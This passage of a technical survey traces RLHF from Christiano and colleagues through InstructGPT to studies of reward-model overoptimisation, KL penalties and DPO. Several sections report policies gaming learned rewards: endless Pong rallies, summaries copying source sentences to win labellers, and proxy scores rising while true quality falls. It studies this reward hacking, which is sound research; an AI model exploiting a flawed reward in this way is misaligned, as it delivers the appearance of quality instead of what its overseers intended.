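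Ilyas and colleagues also checked whether moving in the direction of an update raised the actual return. It generally did early in training, but later the surrogate often rose while the return fell. Using far more data per update largely removed this problem for TRPO, but PPO's steps still consistently lowered the return at the points they examined. The agents still improved over training as a whole, and they do not claim to know why. The simulator computed the reward by a fixed rule in these experiments, so the mismatch came from the surrogate and its optimisation.

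Formal guarantees for the complete PPO algorithm still require a limit on policy change that clipping does not enforce. In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse clipping, a learned critic and repeated use of each batch together. They assume that the average KL divergence from the old policy stays below a fixed budget at every gradient step, and that the critic can represent the true values. One term in their error bound is proportional to that budget times $(1 + 1/\epsilon)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the clip range. Narrowing the clip range from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the second factor from 36 to 121, because a narrower clip discards more of the gradient. Their results do not cover PPO with unrestricted neural networks, the form nearly everyone uses.

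## 2017 to 2022: Policy gradients applied to rewards learned from human judgements

The robot and Atari experiments described so far used fixed rewards. In 2017, the year PPO appeared, Christiano and colleagues trained policies against a reward model that was still learning from human choices. They used PPO's predecessors, A2C and TRPO. Over the next five years, researchers at OpenAI applied the same idea to language models with PPO.

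### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

People compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They could choose the better clip, call the two equally good or decline to compare them. If they declined, the program dropped the pair. People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores out of ten.

Turning choices into rewards takes an assumption about how people choose. Let $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ be the total rewards that the reward model gives the two clips. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a 1952 method for deriving scores from paired comparisons, sets the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to

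$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2)}}.$$

Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which for a clear choice is $-\log$ of the probability the model assigned to that choice.

Suppose the reward model gives clip 1 a total reward of 2 and clip 2 a total of 1. It predicts that a person will choose clip 1 with probability 0.73. If the person does, the loss is 0.31, and a gradient step widens the gap between the totals a little. If the person chooses clip 2, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient narrowing the gap is 2.7 times as large. These opposing steps balance when people choose clip 1 in 73% of such cases, so with enough data the gap settles where the predictions match how often people choose each clip.

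The loss depends only on the difference between the two totals. Adding 10 to both leaves the loss unchanged, so the comparisons do not determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned reward to have mean 0 and a constant standard deviation before passing it to the policy-gradient algorithm.

They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, one accidental wrong choice on a pair with a gap of 10 produces a loss of 10, which can distort the fit. With it, no choice has a predicted probability below 5%, so the loss never exceeds 3.

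### A reward that changes during training

People kept labelling new clips as the policy improved, and the program kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods to cope with this changing reward. A2C and TRPO use each batch once and then discard it, so every update uses scores from the latest reward model. A method that learns from a large store of past experience would mix scores from many earlier versions. TRPO can still explore too little when the reward changes, so they adjusted its entropy bonus, the only setting they changed from its usual value.

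*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested whether discarding old experience is necessary. It compared a PPO version of Christiano and colleagues' method with PEBBLE, which stores past experience and rescores all of it whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better in most of the tests on simulated robots, with especially large gains on object-handling tasks. It therefore makes sense to avoid outdated scores when the reward model changes, but doing so doesn't require policy gradients.

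On eight simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched training on the true reward by using 700 human comparisons, though learning was less stable. Each human-labelled result came from a single run. Human labels ranged from about half as efficient as labels computed from the true reward to equally efficient, except on one task, where they were better. In that task, people had been asked to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, which gave it a useful hint. Christiano and colleagues also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour with no existing reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

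The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal on most of the seven games but often fell short of agents trained on the real score. On Q\*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, the agent beat one trained on the real score with A3C, the asynchronous predecessor of A2C. The A3C agent rarely passed another car by chance, whereas people rewarded any progress towards passing one.

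Christiano and colleagues also tested using labels only from the start of training. The resulting reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained player loses many points and wins few, which probably explains why the reward model learned more about losing than about winning from the early clips. The true reward never changed, but the policy reached situations that the labels did not cover, as in the corridor example with a bonus for entering cell 4.

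### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters. They trained it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and posts from the website Reddit. Labellers chose the best of four answers rather than the better of two, so that each reading of a prompt covered more answers. The loss is the same as before, except that the denominator has four terms instead of two.

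A language model starts with something that a randomly initialised robot controller lacks, which is the ability to write fluent text. Optimising the reward alone can destroy it. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy for positive sentiment without any restraint, it produced strings of cheerful words that made no sense. They therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model from which training started. The objective for a prompt $x$ becomes

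$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Since the KL divergence is itself an average over answers drawn from $\pi$, both terms fit inside one expectation, and PPO can maximise the *penalised reward*

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This reward depends on $\theta$, whereas the derivation of REINFORCE assumed that the reward did not. This adds one term to the gradient, $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$, which is zero for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias. The program can therefore treat $R$ as an ordinary score.

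For Reddit summaries, the penalty coefficient $\beta$ was 0.03. A summary whose log-probability is 20 nats higher than under the reference policy therefore receives a penalty of 0.6. The reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 on the reference policy's own summaries, so a modest improvement in score can offset the penalty for a large move away from the reference policy.

Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence, such as 10 nats for cheerful text, and adjusted $\beta$ after each batch:

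$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e), \qquad e = \text{clip}\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}} - \text{target}}{\text{target}},\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right).$$

The coefficient rises when the policy is too far away and falls when it is too close. It changes by at most 2% per batch, so doubling it takes at least 35 batches.

This penalty and PPO's clip both compare the current policy with an earlier one, but the clip uses the policy from one batch ago, while the penalty uses a fixed reference policy. Suppose an answer becomes 5% more probable with every batch. Its probability ratio stays well below the clipping threshold of 1.2, so clipping never affects it, but after 100 batches the answer is about 130 times as probable as at the start. The penalty measures this whole increase, which is 4.9 nats in log-probability. Clipping can only remove a sample's gradient, whereas the penalty lowers the reward and so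 can reverse the direction of the update.

### The optimum of the penalised objective

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for $r$ in the objective cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves

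$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled.

In the question about Australia's capital, the reference policy is right 60% of the time, and a correct answer scores 1. The optimal policy is right 80% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 92% with $\beta = 0.5$, and almost always with $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ can also make a very rare answer common. If one answer in a million scores 2 points higher than everything else, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ gives that answer more than 99% of the time, whether or not that score is accurate.

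Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use this solution to explain why the penalty is necessary even if the reward is perfect. Without it, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring text. If two good answers score 1.00 and 0.99, it never gives the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalised optimum multiplies the first answer's probability by only about 1.1 relative to the second's, so the policy can still give either. The paper treats the reference policy as a prior belief about what to write and $e^{r/\beta}$ as evidence, which makes the optimum the updated belief given by Bayes' rule. It concludes that the method succeeds because its target is a sensible distribution, not because it maximises reward.

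That interpretation is mathematically exact, but the evidence may still be inaccurate. If the reward model scores an answer wrongly, the error carries over to the optimal policy through Bayes' rule. Experiments are needed to show whether the penalty prevents overoptimisation in practice.

PPO does not necessarily reach this optimum either. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best reward a smaller GPT-2 could achieve at various divergences, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. After two million sampled answers, the number used in their main experiments, PPO's policies still scored well below these estimates. Longer training closed most of the gap.

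### Labels collected before and during training

For the two style tasks, 5,000 human choices were enough to train policies whose text labellers preferred to the original model's in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. Using 20,000 choices did not clearly improve the results, and it made no difference whether labellers judged text from the original model or from the policy during training.

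Summarisation needed 60,000 human choices, and when they were collected may have mattered. In the online version, Ziegler and colleagues collected labels throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from the pretrained language model and using every label so far. The offline version used the same number of labels, all on the original model's summaries. Ziegler and colleagues state in their introduction that labellers preferred the online policy 71% of the time for Reddit posts, but their results table gives 64% for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles.

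These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each policy came from one training run and runs varied a lot. On Reddit posts, the policy trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which is hard to explain except as noise. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the online version's lead on an automatic measure of summary quality may also be largely noise.

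Online labelling was also hard to run. A bug in data collection, reward modelling or policy training stopped all three. By the time quality checks identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches: collect labels, train the reward model, freeze it while training the policy against it, then collect labels on the new policy's answers.

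Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this procedure on small language models. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the whole method.) A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human labellers, so the researchers could measure the true reward. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. For most versions, the gains shrank after the third round. Restarting each round from the original supervised policy was reliable, while policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Every version still showed some overoptimisation after four rounds, so retraining reduces but does not eliminate the problem that Christiano and colleagues saw in Pong.

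### Copied sentences and a reversed sign

The summarisation results showed a different kind of error. Labellers preferred the trained policy's summaries to those written by people in 96% of cases for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, a suspiciously good result for a 2019 model. Ziegler and colleagues found that the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Labellers slightly preferred an even simpler method that copied only the first three sentences.

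Copying made summaries more accurate. Ziegler and colleagues judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from this policy to be accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Some labellers apparently relied on checking whether a sentence appeared in the source, which is quick to do. In a four-way choice, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labellers only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

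More labels of the same kind would not have fixed this. The reward model may have predicted the labellers' choices well, but those choices did not match what the researchers wanted. A learned reward can therefore be wrong either because the network mispredicts human choices or because those choices are a poor measure of quality.

One run failed because a change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write what people liked least. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training still kept the policy close to natural language. In terms of the formula above, the policy was moving towards $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which favours fluent text with the lowest reward. The instructions had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon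 wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

### Better labels for summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) returned to Reddit posts with larger models and much more attention to the labellers. The team collected labels in batches, trained each labeller on shared examples, answered questions in a chat room and dismissed the worst performers. On a test set of paired summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

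The policy now began as a model trained to imitate human summaries. Stiennon and colleagues trained the reward model on about 65,000 pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, then ran PPO with a penalty coefficient of 0.05. They gave the critic its own network because, if it shared parameters with the policy, early critic updates could damage what the policy had learned in pretraining. The critic started as a copy of the reward model, which had already been trained to predict which summaries people preferred.

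Labellers preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The policies had learned to write longer summaries, which accounted for part of the gain. After an adjustment for length, labellers still preferred the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter policy about 65% of the time, roughly 5 points less than before.

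The reward model itself favoured longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also found that optimising too far for an earlier reward model's score made summaries worse. Other researchers later measured this effect in detail.

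### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the recipe from summaries to almost any written request. They started from GPT-3, an OpenAI model with up to 175 billion parameters, and used prompts that customers had submitted, along with some that labellers had written. The process had three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts. This is *supervised fine-tuning*.
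2. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
3. PPO trained the supervised model against the reward model on 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels.

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, which makes labelling efficient but creates a statistical trap. Each answer appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model saw the same answers again and again and overfitted within a single pass over the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses:

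$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}},$$

where $K$ is the number of ranked answers, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and the rejected answer in each pair.

PPO used a clip range of 0.2 and a penalty coefficient of 0.02. It made one pass over each batch of 512 answers, in eight minibatches, so each answer contributed to a single gradient step. Clipping had less effect than in PPO's original robot experiments, which reused data much more, because a ratio could differ from 1 only after updates on earlier minibatches of the same batch.

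Training with PPO made the model worse at some standard language tests. On DROP, a test of reading comprehension with arithmetic, the 175-billion-parameter model's score with a few worked examples in the prompt fell from 35.3 to 27.8. Ouyang and colleagues countered this by adding a term that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big],$$

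with $\kappa = 27.8$. The DROP score recovered to 33.3, and labellers liked the answers about as much as before. "InstructGPT" usually means this version.

A stronger KL penalty did not have the same effect. On the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to as much as 2, a hundred times its normal value. The reward fell sharply, but the test scores never fully recovered. This is probably because the penalty measures divergence only on the policy's answers to the training prompts, so it does not directly restrain changes in how the model handles other kinds of text, which the pretraining term covers.

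Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters. These comparisons combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Labellers also preferred the largest InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size, 73% to 27%, which is better evidence that the steps after supervised fine-tuning helped. On tasks that required using only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

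Labellers who had supplied none of the training data showed similar preferences to those who had, so the policy had not merely learned one group's quirks. But both groups came from the same hiring companies, and the original labellers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues state that the model reflects the preferences of these contractors, the researchers who instructed them and OpenAI's customers, not human values in general.

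The policy picked up some of the labellers' habits. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedged answers to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had asked labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and the reward model then gave higher scores to hedging in general.

### Why PPO became the standard method

The 2026 statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the book with the same main title) attributes PPO's early dominance to its ability to use a learned reward while controlling how far the policy drifts. This only partly explains PPO's dominance, because the penalty that limits drift from the reference policy is applied to the reward and so works equally well with A2C or even REINFORCE.

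PPO had practical advantages over the methods Christiano and colleagues had used. It was simpler to run than TRPO, and it could reuse each batch of answers, which matters when a large model has to generate every answer token by token.

Convenience and history probably also influenced the choice of PPO. OpenAI had developed the algorithm, and Ziegler and colleagues used the company's existing code with most of its default settings. Stiennon and colleagues followed their method. Ouyang and colleagues followed both in the InstructGPT paper, which John Schulman, the lead author of the TRPO and PPO papers, co-wrote. None of the three language-model projects reported a comparison between PPO and another policy-gradient algorithm. Their results show that reinforcement learning on a learned reward can work very well, but they are not evidence that PPO is the best algorithm for it.

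PPO also required a lot of memory. Training the largest InstructGPT model involved a policy and a fixed reference policy with 175 billion parameters each, and a reward model and a critic with 6 billion each. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 720 gigabytes, and training the policy and critic requires several times their own size for gradients and optimiser data. Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward model and critic small partly to save memory and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was unstable.

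Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about \$25 in computing and \$36 in labelling at the US minimum wage. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy with PPO, along with thousands of hours of labelling. For the largest InstructGPT model, PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second), compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. PPO used about 12 times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning, but less than 2% as much as the original training. A company that had already paid to train GPT-3 could easily afford it. Groups with less hardware had more reason to look for simpler methods. Some later methods removed the critic, while others, such as the direct alignment algorithms that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*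 covers, trained the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

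## 2022 to 2026: Measuring when a higher learned reward means worse results

Stiennon and colleagues found that summaries got worse when optimised too far for a reward model's score. Measuring such a decline precisely is expensive because people have to judge new answers at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a larger reward model. They could then track both the proxy reward and the true reward, as scored by the larger model, throughout training.

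### A reward model in place of people

The larger model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. Gao and colleagues called it the *gold* reward model and defined its score as the true reward. They sampled pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts and marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, which gave them 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing.

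The main policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained to imitate human-written answers. Gao and colleagues optimised it against each proxy using PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. They also used *best-of-n*, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without training the policy. They used the KL divergence to measure how far each method had moved from the initial policy. For best-of-n this is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.4 nats for $n = 10$ and 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

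With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The pattern is clear only in averages over many prompts. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100, about a tornado, had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000, about a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge answer's.

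The gold model also makes mistakes, as the pothole example shows. The experiment measures how a proxy departs from the model that labelled its training data. It doesn't measure the errors people make when labelling, such as preferring copied sentences in Ziegler and colleagues' summaries. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another, so results from a synthetic setup may not apply to human judges.

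### The fitted curves

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.

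The derivative of the PPO formula is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, which is zero at

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

At that point $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, so the bracket in the formula equals $\beta$ and the height of the peak is $\beta\, d_{\text{peak}}$. The gain is gone when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, at $e \approx 2.7$ times the peak distance. The following figures use $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, which are illustrative values and not measured ones:

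| $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

In this example, the first 4 nats produce 80% of the possible gain, and the next 16 produce the rest. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance.

Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying different forms on their data, so a good fit to the same data is weak evidence for either. The best-of-n formula has better support, because they settled on it using values of $n$ up to 1,000 and it then accurately predicted the results of an experiment with $n$ up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The PPO formula is less certain. Its slope at $d = 0$ is infinite, which cannot be right, and Gao and colleagues say it probably fails there. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ makes the slope finite but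 gave much worse predictions at large distances.

### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. For PPO, a single value of $\alpha$ worked for every proxy size, and $\beta$ fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Small changes in $\beta$ have large effects because it appears in an exponent. In the illustrative example, lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 1.79 to 3.09.

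Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a similar effect of size with newer models. They trained language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict the scores, from 0 to 9, of a larger gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, without first reasoning in writing. They then used these smaller judges to train three policies with GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no critic. With larger judges, the policies' scores from the gold judge generally peaked higher and started falling later, but they had all fallen badly by the end of training. By then, most policies were getting the highest possible score from the judge used to train them.

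More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences, and optimising against them brought little gain. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the test loss only from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693) and left the gold score unchanged. A single pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a much better gold score. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of data. They were also surprised that larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to pass the threshold, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI.

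A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

### PPO compared with best-of-n

Results took far more KL divergence to peak and then decline under PPO than under best-of-n. Best-of-n stays close to the initial policy because it can make an answer at most $n$ times as probable as before, whereas PPO's changes can accumulate because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. Without a penalty, PPO's KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, $d$, grew at a roughly steady rate.

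This does not mean that PPO exploits the proxy less, since a policy can also change in ways that affect neither reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a good measure of optimisation within one method but not across methods. When they compared PPO and best-of-n at equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but its gold score eventually peaked higher than that of best-of-n.

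### Whether a KL penalty helps

The KL penalty in InstructGPT and its predecessors was supposed to prevent this kind of decline. Gao and colleagues tested several penalty coefficients with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

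The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, as expected, because the optimum of the penalised objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL divergence. But the gold reward did not rise with it, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO's built-in limit on each update also slows the growth of the KL divergence. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

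Liu and colleagues likewise found that a KL penalty did not prevent the decline in their experiments. But two papers from 2025 seem to show that the penalty can help. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, raising PPO's penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* reports that, with an ordinary reward model, a policy trained with the penalty did much better than one trained without it. The penalty became unnecessary once the reward model was retrained to give cautious scores to unfamiliar answers.

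These results are compatible with Gao and colleagues'. If an unpenalised run goes past its peak, a penalty that acts like early stopping will produce a better final policy. Showing that the penalty does more than this would require comparing it with the unpenalised run at the same KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues did. The early-stopping effect alone can be valuable in practice, because nobody can see the peak during training without a gold model, and a penalty at least keeps the policy from drifting indefinitely.

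The penalty also holds back useful changes along with harmful ones. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, drops it on the grounds that such a model has to move far from its starting point. Its reward comes from checking final answers, which removes the errors of a learned reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that other recent systems with rule-based rewards have dropped the penalty too, but warns that doing so is risky when a reward model or a language-model judge supplies the score. In the paper's experiments on Reddit summaries, resetting the reference policy during training gave better results.

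A penalty for moving away from the initial model can do harm even when the reward is faulty. In one case in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was already suppressing reward hacking and had reached 97.8% accuracy. Raising the penalty coefficient to 0.3 pulled the policy back towards the initial model's mixture of good and bad answers, and accuracy fell to 82.1%. The penalty therefore helps only if the initial model behaves better than the policy that training would otherwise reach.

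### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Another defence is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the proxy. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new proxy for each. Every round covers $d/k$, and the gains add up to

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

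Using $k$ rounds instead of one raises the gold score by $\beta d \log k$ at the same total distance. In the illustrative example, four rounds would raise it from 1.79 to 4.28.

The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up from one round to the next. It also relies on the formula at short distances, where the formula is least reliable. The predicted gain grows without limit as the number of rounds $k$ increases, so Gao and colleagues expect the estimate to hold only up to some maximum $k$.

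Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment supports the direction of this estimate but not its details. The gold scores of first-round policies fell below zero beyond about 200 nats, while those of fourth-round policies stayed above zero. But the formula describes a policy that continues from where the last round ended, and that version's average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. The more reliable version restarted each round, so its distances did not accumulate across rounds. The experiment is an imperfect test of the formula because training in each round could run far past the peak, while the formula's advantage comes from keeping rounds short.

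### The same curve without policy gradients

Best-of-n makes no gradient updates and still overoptimises, so policy gradients cannot be the only cause. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, provides another test because it trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

DPO starts from the optimum $\pi^*$ of the KL-penalised objective. Write $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ for the penalty coefficient. An answer's reward is then $\beta_{\text{KL}} \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which leaves a loss that depends only on the policy's own probabilities for the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$:

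$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-h}}, \qquad h = \beta_{\text{KL}} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta_{\text{KL}} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

Training on this loss is supervised learning and requires no sampling from the policy. A small $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ still allows large changes to the policy. For example, if people choose one answer over another 73% of the time, the loss is smallest at $h = 1$. With $\beta_{\text{KL}} = 0.1$, reaching $h = 1$ requires raising the odds of the first answer against the second by a factor of about 22,000.

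In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta_{\text{KL}}$. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell for all three losses. Many runs with a small $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ performed best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

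Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form they had used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the general shape of the curve than for the logarithm in the PPO formula.

The cause may differ from that in PPO, where a reward model repeatedly scores new and unfamiliar answers. DPO never scores new answers, but its loss does little to constrain their probability. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and two conflicting comparisons, one favouring the first answer over the second and one the reverse. A policy that splits its probability between those two answers minimises the loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third, which appears in neither comparison. Accuracy at ranking pairs is also a poor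 guide to quality here, since it had little or no correlation with the win rate for DPO and SLiC.

Other experiments had broadly similar results. In *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), several losses of this kind reached similar peaks at similar KL divergences. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared offline and online training with the IPO loss. The offline version learned from a fixed set of answers, while the online version learned from the policy's own answers, ranked by a preference model trained on the same human data. Both overoptimised on all four datasets, but the online version generally had a higher gold win rate at the same KL divergence, and its peak was higher on every dataset. Training on the policy's own answers, as PPO does, was therefore an advantage here, although the experiment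 did not test PPO.

### How the peak depends on the amount of data

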